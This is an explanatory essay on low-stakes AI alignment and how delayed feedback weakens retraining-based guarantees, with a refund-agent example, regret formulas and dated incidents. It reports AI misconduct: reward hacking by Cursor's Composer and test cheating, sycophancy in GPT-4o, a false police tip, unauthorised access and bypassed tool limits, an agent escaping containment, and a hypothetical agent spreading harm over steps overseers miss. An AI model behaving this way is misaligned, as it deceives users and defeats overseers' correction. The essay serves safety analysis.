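# Delayed feedback and the fast-feedback assumption in low-stakes AI alignment

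## What low-stakes alignment assumes about the speed of feedback

Low-stakes alignment, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined in April 2021, is a special case of the AI alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that act as the people responsible for them intend. In this case, no small number of the system's decisions matters much, and only its average behaviour over a long run counts. This case is attractive because developers do not have to foresee every mistake. They can put the system to work, watch what it does, and train the mistakes away before they add up to serious harm. This works only if somebody recognises mistakes soon after the system makes them, but for many decisions that people might hand to AI, such as a loan, a hiring choice, or a change to a large program, the real result shows only after months or years.

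### Basic terms

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to approve or refuse about 100 refund requests a day. Each evening, an employee scores every decision from that day with help from another AI model. The shop retrains the agent on those scores overnight, and the updated agent takes over in the morning.

The score is the *reward*, the number used in training to make some kinds of decision more common and others rarer. The member of staff is the *overseer*, the person, possibly helped by AI, whose judgement determines the reward. *Online training* means continuing to train a model on the decisions it makes while in use, whereas the older practice is to train it once and then leave it unchanged.

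The shop has a good reason to keep training. Suppose the agent trained on requests about clothing, and in November the shop starts selling phones or fraudsters learn to forge delivery photographs. The inputs now differ from those in training, which machine learning researchers call *distribution shift*, and the agent's good record on last year's requests is no longer much evidence of how it will perform. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an earlier essay by Christiano, distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. A batch guarantee ensures good performance on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Christiano considered it more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario, because data that arrive after training normally come from a different distribution. An online guarantee covers any sequence of cases, but ensures only that total performance over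 the sequence will be close to that of the best fixed competitor in some comparison class.

Online learning is the branch of theory that studies such guarantees. In his foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains that the data arrive one at a time, that the algorithm must predict before it receives feedback, and that the source of the data may even be an adversary, like the fraudsters. There is then no fixed test distribution on which to measure error, so researchers measure *regret*, the total value lost compared with a reference policy. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses the best single decision in hindsight as the reference. Regret after T rounds is then the algorithm's total loss minus that decision's total loss, in the worst case over all permitted sequences of losses. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall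 per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds is an average shortfall of 0.01 per round.

Two conditions in Hazan's set-up reappear in Christiano's definition. First, losses must be bounded, since otherwise an adversary could make the first round's loss so much larger than all later ones that no algorithm could ever recover. Second, the loss is revealed as soon as the algorithm commits to a decision, before the next round begins.

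Real feedback is often less complete than that. Cesa-Bianchi's example is a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the emails it let through. The refund agent has a similar gap in its feedback, because a fraudulent claim it approved may show up in the accounts, while an honest customer it refused may shop elsewhere without complaining.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect more data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that all the AI systems in the world together cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from humans. If they try, developers keep collecting data and retraining, and the behaviour changes before anything irreversibly bad happens.

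Under this assumption, distribution shift is no longer a separate problem. When the phones arrive, the refund agent may make bad decisions for some days. The overseer scores those decisions, the nightly training uses the scores, and the agent adapts. Since each decision is low-stakes, the mistakes made during this period do little harm in total, and the shop doesn't need to anticipate phones. The remaining problem is to find a good reward, one that gives high scores to the right decisions on the cases that actually occur and that training can optimise without too much difficulty. Alignment researchers often call this *outer alignment*, and use *inner alignment* for the problem of making a model pursue the objective robustly, including on inputs it has never met. One early reader of Christiano's proposal remarked that the need to generalise remains. The model no longer has to generalise far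 beyond its training data, but the reward still has to be right on unfamiliar cases.

Something close to this loop already runs in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. The cycle takes about five hours, and users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

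The model also found two ways to cheat. Cursor had at first thrown out training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the bad score. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward contained no penalty for code it had not written. Staff noticed the drop in editing through monitoring and changed the reward. More training on the same faulty reward would not have helped in either case, because that training had produced the behaviour. Cursor could fix the reward while the damage was still small because the loop was fast and the problem was visible within it. Jackson and colleagues expect this to get harder in one respect, because agents working on longer tasks may return to the user only every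 few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, though each piece would judge a complete result.

### The formula

Christiano's formal version starts with a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and the AI's outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T]. T is the *horizon*, the number of decisions over which one adds up performance.

U[t](y) is the expected utility if someone makes the AI output y at decision t and the AI is aligned at every later step. Assuming later alignment isolates the effect of a single decision. For the refund agent, U[t](refuse) is the expected value of refusing this request and then having an aligned agent handle all later requests. It includes all the consequences of the refusal, such as the loss of purchases that an offended customer would have made over the next five years.

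The *stake per decision*, ρ, is the largest difference that the choice of output can make to U[t]. Even if the shop never refunds more than $40, ρ may be $100 because it includes the cost of losing customers.

The *latency*, k, is the number of decisions between an action and the first decision by a model trained on that action. Christiano defines it as a constant such that one can train on all data up to time t before the decision at time t+k. With 100 requests a day and training every night, k is 100.

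The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor". The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and symbols as Christiano, and in both a setting is low-stakes when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. For the shop, ρk is $100 × 100, or $10,000, which is small for a business with millions in sales but large for a market stall.

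If the unknown constant is set to 1, the bound on the loss over a year (T = 36,500, √T ≈ 191) is $1.9 million, about half the worst conceivable loss, ρT, of $3.65 million. Per decision, the bound is $52 after one year and $26 after four, and it keeps falling. If the shop retrains weekly instead, k is 700 and the first-year bound rises to more than $13 million, which guarantees nothing because it is far above the worst conceivable loss. The bound drops below the worst case only once √T exceeds k, which takes 100 days with nightly training and more than 13 years with weekly training. Learning theorists have proved tighter bounds for delayed feedback in well-behaved problems, but even these crude figures show that "low-stakes" depends as much on the speed of feedback as on the size of each possible loss.

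Christiano's argument that the goal is attainable goes as follows, for the simple case k = 1. Write y\*[t] for the output of an aligned model as capable as the real one. The value of acting well throughout is U[0](y\*[0]), and the value actually obtained is U[T](y[T]). Because U assumes alignment from the next step on, the value after the real decision at t equals the value of an aligned decision at t+1, that is, U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1]). The long-run loss therefore breaks up into a sum with one term for each decision:

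U[0](y\*[0]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σ ( U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) )

No term can exceed ρ. The sum is the regret of the real sequence of models against the aligned ones, which online learning methods can limit. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, has a regret bound of the required form when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one) and the aligned model is a fixed target.

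Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Christiano acknowledges that a proof is out of reach for them. He argues heuristically that when gradient descent fails to find the best model, the failure should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, and that the bound should be relative to the best model that training can find. He would revise this view if experiments showed such bounds to be a problem in practice. The derivation also assumes that the reward matches U exactly, which Christiano concedes it cannot, since some decisions depend on facts that give no feedback for years. Buhl and colleagues allow for imperfection by adding a term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of cases that the system still gets wrong once training has converged. This term grows in proportion to T, so its average over time does not fall as the system runs longer.

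A limit on total loss would also offer little protection if a few decisions carried most of the value. Arbital describes a predictor that is as good as a human overall and far better than any human at some trivial detail. Its extra accuracy on that detail can make up for being completely wrong whenever a prediction matters. A low-stakes setting rules out this failure because no small set of decisions matters much.

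### An assumption about the environment

Christiano presents the low-stakes setting as a subproblem for research and does not claim that the world satisfies its assumption. He divides alignment roughly into low stakes and the handling of catastrophes, and takes low stakes first as the easier half. Buhl and colleagues, who apply the definition to a concrete deployment, expect that the assumption will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

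A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change to its infrastructure or government must happen in small steps spread over thousands of days. He warns that AI systems could still ruin such a world, because things can get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which humans understand. Retraining does not prevent this if the overseer gives each piece a good score.

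Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, liked the assumption when it appeared but doubted that it isolated an especially clean subproblem. He suggested that one could just as well assume the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward function. Christiano replied that he did not know what this would mean when a reward function could reasonably be extended from the training cases to a new case in several ways. Shah had in mind a reward function defined for every possible state of the world, which would leave only one correct extension. Christiano doubted that anyone could say what such a function takes as its input.

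Christiano and Shah came to agree on a different reason for preferring the low-stakes assumption, which Shah had proposed. Low stakes describe the environment, which is an input to the problem, whereas "the AI is trying to do the right thing" describes the AI system, which is the output. A researcher who makes an assumption about the output can easily end up assuming the solution. Low stakes are a property of the task, so the definition does not excuse a training method that creates high stakes of its own. Christiano admitted that the separation is imperfect, because U depends partly on the training procedure.

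This is a practical advantage for anyone who has to judge a deployment, because the shop can check its refund limit, daily volume and training schedule without any theory of the agent's goals. But all three could be in order, with ρ at $100 and k at a single day, while the overseer scores each evening only what is visible that evening. The day's log does not show that a bank later reversed a payment or that a customer never came back, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the consequences of a decision appear months later.

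## Stating which delays the claim covers

How much of the guarantee holds depends on what the shop uses as its reward. There is no established standard for judging whether a deployment with late consequences is low-stakes. The steps below come from separate fields, including online learning, statistics and AI safety. The first step is to say exactly which delays the claim covers, because "fast feedback" can mean two things.

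### Waiting for the outcome or estimating it

Suppose fraudsters find a way to collect their money twice. They get a $40 refund from the shop, then dispute the original payment with their bank, which takes another $40 back from the shop. The bank's notice arrives up to 90 days after the refund. This wait is the *outcome delay*, d, the time between an action and when somebody can observe its real result.

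If the shop uses the observed outcome as the reward, it cannot train on a decision until the 90 days have passed, so d becomes part of the latency. At 100 requests a day, k rises from 100 to 9,100 decisions, and ρk from $10,000 to $910,000. With the unknown constant again set to 1, the bound on total loss takes more than 2,200 years to drop below the worst conceivable loss. Retraining every hour instead of every night would hardly help, since the wait for the bank accounts for 9,000 of the 9,100 decisions.

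The shop can instead have the overseer estimate each evening how that day's decisions will turn out, and train on the estimates. Then k stays at 100. But training now keeps only the estimated loss small. If the estimates lead the agent to the wrong choice in 2% of cases, at up to $100 each, the shop can lose $2 per decision, or $73,000 a year, however often it retrains.

Buhl and colleagues build their safety case on immediate judgements of this kind. Their example is an AI research agent that works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and then sends back a paper. AI models debate whether each of the agent's actions was right, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and the developers retrain the agent on the verdicts every k steps. They do this without waiting to find out whether the paper's conclusions are correct, which may take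 years.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in the judge's verdicts to average out during training, and worry only about systematic ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train models under imperfect evaluators, also warns that systematic errors give a model an incentive to fit them. A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels avoids some of the weaker model's errors but not all. Delayed consequences easily produce systematic errors. An overseer who sees $40 leave the account every evening, but never sees an offended customer stay away, will consistently score refusals too high. The agent will learn to refuse more often, and faster training will make it learn this sooner.

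Training can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that optimising AI-generated research for human approval concentrates its errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. In most fields, later experiments or events in the world eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues do not think alignment research can rely on this kind of correction, because a mistaken safety verdict could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The shop is better placed because its overseer's mistakes about fraud come to light within 90 days, before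 the losses are large enough to put it out of business.

### What "in subjective expectation" gives up

No reward can match U exactly when some of the facts will not be known for years. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) therefore requires the system to do as well as the aligned model only "in subjective expectation", instead of for every sequence of events that might occur. He thinks this leaves the basic picture unchanged, and refers to a section of an earlier post for similar issues.

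That post, Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), asks when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. One might want the better-informed party to be more accurate about every quantity, but this is impossible, because even learning a true fact will move some estimates the wrong way. If the overseer learns that a customer has returned three parcels this month, she will reasonably suspect fraud, even if this customer is honest. Christiano therefore judges both sets of beliefs from a third point of view. Let 𝔼 stand for the expectations of the shop's owner, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the agent's. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's, from the owner's point of view, if

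𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every sufficiently simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. X could be the loss from refusing a particular customer. Suppose the owner learns that the overseer puts this loss at about $20 and the agent puts it at about $60. Under dominance the owner still expects about $20, because she thinks that the overseer has already taken into account everything useful in the agent's view.

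First, the shop gives up protection against bad luck and shared ignorance with this kind of guarantee. A guarantee in expectation is an average over the futures that somebody considers possible, whereas a regret bound holds for every permitted sequence. The actual future may be one of the bad ones. Suppose banks start accepting disputes after two years instead of 90 days, and nobody foresaw the change. An aligned agent of equal ability would have approved the same refunds, so the real agent has done as well as the aligned one, but the shop has still lost the money.

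The guarantee also depends on whose expectations 𝔼 describes. In Christiano's example, a company's engineers believe that their AI serves its users reasonably well, but a user with different beliefs may disagree. Similarly, a developer may expect good results from a deployment, but a regulator who knows something the overseer doesn't need not share that expectation. One commenter on the post asked why anybody should trust a judgment made from a less informed point of view than their own. Christiano replied that if that point of view gives no reason to expect a trick, either there will be no trick or the point of view is too weak to reveal it. He still thought people should be fairly content to learn that they would expect good outcomes if they knew little chemistry, even though the AI might cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have predicted.

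He defends the weaker guarantee by arguing that people work on AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes the reason for this expectation has addressed the problem, even if bad things may still happen. This is a sensible standard for choosing research problems, but someone approving a deployment needs more, because the damage depends on what actually happens. They may have to show that the business or its customers could survive the overseer being wrong.

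The concession does the most harm where the agent knows something about the late outcome that the overseer does not. According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, this harm cannot occur if the overseer's reward is an efficient estimate of true utility relative to the agent, meaning that the agent cannot predict in which direction the estimate is wrong. Maximising the reward is then, from the agent's perspective, the same as maximising true utility. The article warns that this condition is difficult to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

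After thousands of claims, for instance, the refund agent may have learned that a certain kind of delivery photograph often precedes a bank dispute. An aligned agent that knew this would refuse those claims, but the real agent approves them because the overseer sees nothing wrong with the photographs and rewards approval. The reward can therefore work even if the overseer is wrong about the next 90 days, as long as the agent could not have predicted her errors. The shop can partly test this by checking whether anything in the agent's records predicts which of the overseer's past estimates were wrong.

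### Where a slow harm enters the formula

A harm counts in ρ on the day of the act, even if it surfaces a year later, so faster feedback would not change ρ. Likewise, the shop's $100 already accounts for customers who have yet to leave.

Late feedback therefore increases the latency k if the shop waits for the outcome, or makes the reward less accurate if it doesn't. The training record for the day of the decision shows which problem occurred. If the decision had no score yet, the latency was too long. If it had a wrong score, the reward was at fault, and retraining sooner would have spread the error.

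"The delay" also has several stages, each with a different cause. The table gives invented dates for two cases. In one, the refund agent approves a claim from a fraudster who later disputes the payment. In the other, a coding agent adds a page to a company's payroll program and leaves out the check on who may open it.

| Stage | Refund agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The harm begins | Day 0: the shop pays the refund | Day 240: an employee reads colleagues' salaries |
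| Somebody can see it | Day 60: the bank's notice arrives | Day 365: an auditor finds the open page |
| Somebody traces it to the AI | Day 63: the bookkeeper matches the notice to the refund | Day 380: engineers work out which agent or person wrote the line |
| The overseer labels the decision | Day 64 | Day 381 |
| Training changes the model | Day 65 | Day 395 |
| The change reaches every running copy | Day 71: the phone app updates last | Day 425: the last customer installs the new model |
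| Somebody repairs the past damage | Day 100: the shop wins back the disputed payment | Day 450 for the code, never for the salaries already read |

If the shop trains only on observed outcomes, k for this refund counts the decisions made from day 0 to day 65 on the website, and to day 71 in the phone app. At 100 requests a day, that is at least 6,500 decisions. Most of the delay is the bank's 60 days. The bookkeeper's three days add more than the overnight training, but both are small by comparison. Buhl and colleagues include an effective process for updating multiple copies in their list of what a developer has to demonstrate. When many copies share one model, k has to include the decisions of all of them, so a thousand copies each making 50 decisions a day add 50,000 to k for every day of delay.

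The latency k doesn't include repair, because it ends with the first decision by a retrained model. Losses that continue until somebody repairs the damage count toward U, and so toward ρ. For example, retraining the coding agent on day 395 makes its new code safer but doesn't fix the code it has already written. If it makes 50 changes a day and one in a thousand lacks a permission check, it has left about 20 pages open by then, and somebody has to find each one.

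In practice the company would not wait a year to train. A reviewer would see the same day that the new page works and passes its tests, and would give it a good score. With nightly retraining, k is then 50 decisions, which looks excellent, but the failure lies entirely in the reward. Each of the 20 or so open pages earned a good score, so training has encouraged the habit. Passing tests are not always good evidence, either. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.7, one of its earlier models, which by default tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks.

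The stages from visibility to labelling still matter when the reward is an estimate, because they determine how soon the overseer learns that her scores are wrong. Labelling the page the auditor found would correct only that page's score and leave the other wrong scores in the training data. The company also has to change how reviewers score new pages, much as Cursor's staff had to change Composer's reward, because every training run repeats the mistake until it does.

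The stages need not come in this order. If the auditor had looked on day 100, she would have found the open page 140 days before anybody misused it, and only a repair would have been needed. How long such flaws stay hidden is an empirical question. It also makes sense to combine the two kinds of reward, with an estimate on the first evening and a corrected score once the outcome is known. Each kind of consequence then has its own latency, and the claim should give them separately. For the refund agent, the claim might be that mistakes visible in the day's log reach training overnight, bank disputes reach it within about three months, and lost customers never reach it, so the scores include only the overseer's guess about them.

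### Many harmless steps

Some harms have no single act from which to measure the delay. Suppose that a loss of $1 billion requires 100 conditions, such as an extra administrator account, a slightly higher alarm threshold and a backup that runs less often. None does any damage without the rest, and an agent could bring them about one at a time over several months. The overseer would then have to decide whether to score each step as harmful.

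Christiano's definition gives an answer, though an awkward one. U is calculated as if an aligned AI acts from the next step on, and an aligned AI would not create the other 99 conditions after the first, so the first step costs nothing. The same holds for every step before the last, which costs the full $1 billion because the other 99 conditions are already in place. That makes ρ $1 billion, so the setting is not low-stakes, even though the first 99 steps were harmless when the agent took them.

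The early steps have some cost if other people or accidents could complete the set. Suppose that each missing condition has a 50% chance of arising anyway, independently of the others, and that the aligned agent does not undo existing conditions. With m conditions in place, the expected loss is $1 billion × (1/2)^(100−m), and the proper score for a step is how much it raises this figure. The 80th step then costs about $480, the 90th about $490,000 and the 100th $500 million. The costs of all 100 steps add up to almost exactly $1 billion, as they should, but nearly all of it comes from the last few steps.

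An overseer could instead divide the loss evenly and charge $10 million for every step, which would penalize the agent strongly at the start, while there is still time to retrain it. But creating an administrator account is usually just part of the job, and an agent charged $10 million for it would stop doing useful work. The charge for the 80th step would be about 20,000 times too high. Dividing the loss evenly also would not make the setting low-stakes, because once 99 conditions are in place, the next decision can still cause the full loss, however the earlier ones were scored.

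Exact scores would not be enough either, because the first 80 steps do almost no harm, so training on them would barely change the agent. The agent could then take the last ten steps within one day, before the next retraining. Short latency helps only if the harmful steps are far enough apart for the agent to be retrained between them.

To give the right score, the overseer has to know that the 100 conditions together are dangerous, how many already exist, and how likely the rest are to come about. Counting the existing conditions requires months of records, covering changes by people and by every copy of the agent. A day's log is not enough. If the overseer relies on the agent's own summary, the agent decides which of many small changes to mention.

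Buhl and colleagues use a related quantity, Z, which is the smallest number of individually bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. They argue that an agent with a low enough error rate cannot take Z bad actions in one run. The 100 steps would not count toward Z if the judge rated each one acceptable, and Buhl and colleagues say that their scheme may need other methods to catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

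A follow-up post, *Unexploitable search*, traces part of the problem to tasks with many acceptable answers. If the system is rewarded for honesty, for example, many different pieces of code or research advice may earn full marks, and a misaligned system can choose among them to serve its own ends over time. The alarm threshold in the example could be one such choice, if several settings are equally defensible and the agent always picks the highest. An overseer who scores one answer at a time has no reason to mark any of them down, because each is acceptable, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares the agent's choices over many decisions. The post proposes training the system in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, designed so that at equilibrium the system does not exploit this freedom.

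## Measuring how late failures are found

Few real failures like those of the refund and payroll agents can be dated, because a company has to notice the failure, trace it to the model and choose to publish it. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several accounts detailed enough to date the main steps. Researchers in education, medicine and software engineering have also measured harms that build up too gradually for anyone to report as incidents. The delays in these records range from 15 minutes to about seven months.

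### Incidents with dates

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on Friday, staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

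Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI relied on the good test results and released the update. One of the changes had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the part of the reward that had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

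The ratings came in at once, so the problem was that they favoured the fault, not that feedback was slow. Staff noticed the fault within three days because it showed in single replies and a very large number of people were reading them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. If each of them sent only one message a week and the new version answered them all, it would have given about 357 million replies in five days. Measured in decisions, as the latency k is, that is a long delay. Restoring the old model could not undo actions people had already taken on the new version's advice.

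The false police tip took much longer to discover. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, posing as somebody who might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic learned of the tip on September 28, 72 days later. The company called the police on October 7, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, or on October 8, according to Landymore. The police called the delay unacceptable.

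The website had automatically marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. This prevented harm but also removed the most likely source of feedback. A detective who wasted a day on a false lead might have complained within a week, but the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. Fortune reports that the company was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. If the discovery prompted that change, the latency for this mistake was at least 72 days' worth of decisions.

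The tip belongs to one of four categories in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The others are exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

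An earlier and more serious incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth case, which dated from January.

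A deployment can keep complete logs and still take a long time to detect a failure. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done. The transcript of the January case existed from the start, but nobody had checked it for this kind of behavior.

### Detection time and stopping time

Companies can now stop a model quickly once they decide to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system for halting research jobs. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The remaining delay comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is trying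 to eliminate it.

Those 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training on a search task used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, that a person began to check three minutes later, and that OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* points to the failed kill switch as a likely reason why stopping the job took more than two hours after the person began to check. If the reviewer had given the order at once and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the episode would have lasted less than 20 minutes.

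The same halt would not have helped in the police case, because for 72 days Anthropic had no reason to use it. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent each take one action every ten seconds. Together they take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds, 90,000 in 15 minutes and about 622 million in 72 days. Readers can't infer the 72 days from the 35 seconds, so a developer who claims that a deployment is low-stakes needs to report both times.

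The difference between 15 minutes and 72 days probably comes from how easily each failure could be specified. OpenAI had decided in advance that its research models must not reach the internet, so it could monitor for a definite event. Claude's task involved real web pages from the start, and submitting a form looks much like the rest of such work. Flattery is even harder to specify, which is one reason OpenAI had no test for it.

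Even a clearly forbidden event may come to light through a side effect. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used them to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. Agents that put less strain on the service might have gone unnoticed for longer.

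Halting a model also keeps k from growing, since a stopped model makes no decisions, but this works only for as long as its owner can do without it. After the September case, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, but it could hardly have switched off ChatGPT for eleven days. The company took about a day to replace the flattering update, which was already in use, because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

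### Effects that build up over months

In all these incidents, somebody could see from a transcript that the model had done something wrong. Slow harms often don't show up in any transcript. For example, each answer from a tutoring system may be correct and helpful while its pupils learn less, and nobody can tell without comparing them with pupils who did not use it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. While practising mathematics, some students used a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, some used a tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and the control group had only their books and notes. In practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the control group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In a later exam without the tools,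 the tutor group scored about the same as the control group, but the chatbot group scored 17% lower. The students who had used the chatbot did not realise that they had learned less.

The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the result came quickly, but the loss appeared only because the researchers took the tool away. A developer who trained the chatbot on practice scores could have collected them for years without seeing the loss. Practice scores correctly ranked the tutor above the chatbot, but wrongly ranked the chatbot above no tool. An early measure can therefore be good enough for choosing between two versions of a product and still mislead someone deciding whether to deploy either.

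University grades arrive more slowly. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 30 instructors at a US university, in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. If grades follow a bell curve, a drop of this size moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. A university that adjusted its tutor only in response to final grades could do so two or three times a year.

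Skilled professionals may be affected too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Earlier trials had shown that doctors find more adenomas while such a system is running. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

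This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. But if the doctors lost some of their skill, the usual measure of the AI's performance would not show it, because it covers only examinations with the AI switched on. The full harm would also take longer than three months to appear, since some of the missed adenomas would become cancers only later.

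Software projects show a third kind of delay, in which an early benefit wears off. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, the coding tool whose training loop Jackson and colleagues describe, with about 1,400 similar projects that had not. In the first month after adoption, the projects added about 281% more lines of code than they otherwise would have. The increase fell to 48% in the second month and then disappeared. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 42%, and these increases lasted. The paper's statistical model suggests that the extra warnings and complexity contributed to the later slowdown.

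Composer's reward comes from user reactions, which typically arrive within an hour. A project can become harder to change even if no single edit is bad, so feedback this fast can miss the effect entirely. The study covers open-source projects that were early adopters, and both the tools and their models have improved a great deal since, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

There is also evidence that faster AI-assisted work does not always cause problems later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share that developers later reverted did not rise. That share should have risen if the extra changes had been careless in ways that colleagues soon notice.

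The result is weaker evidence about faults that take longer to find. Developers revert a change when they know that it is bad, and the payroll page without a permission check would have counted as a success until the auditor opened it. Added complexity rarely leads to a reversal, because the code works. With twice as many changes and the same share of reversals, the firm also had about twice as many reversals to make. The study is good evidence that one fast measure of quality stayed steady, but a company in the same position would need a slower measure as well.

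The table compares the cases for which an early measure or a date of discovery is known.

| Case | Early evidence | When the problem showed | How it came to light | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Tests looked good and trial users liked it | About 3 days after release began | Staff watched use and feedback | The model, in about a day; not advice already followed |
| False police tip | No alarm at Anthropic or the police | 72 days | Anthropic found it | Largely, since the police had not acted on it |
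| Unauthorised access in January 2026 | The first search missed it | About 7 months | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR | Not the access itself |
| Agent reaching an outside chatbot | Monitoring raised an alarm | Within 15 minutes | Automatic monitoring | OpenAI stopped the job, but not the questions already sent |
| Practice with a chatbot | Scores rose by 48% | The same session | An exam without the tool | Unknown; students could relearn the material |
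| AI in colonoscopy | Doctors found more adenomas with AI running | Within 3 months | Examinations without AI | Unknown for skill; a later examination may find a missed adenoma |
| Adoption of Cursor | 281% more lines added in the first month | From the third month | Comparison with similar projects | Yes, by rewriting code |

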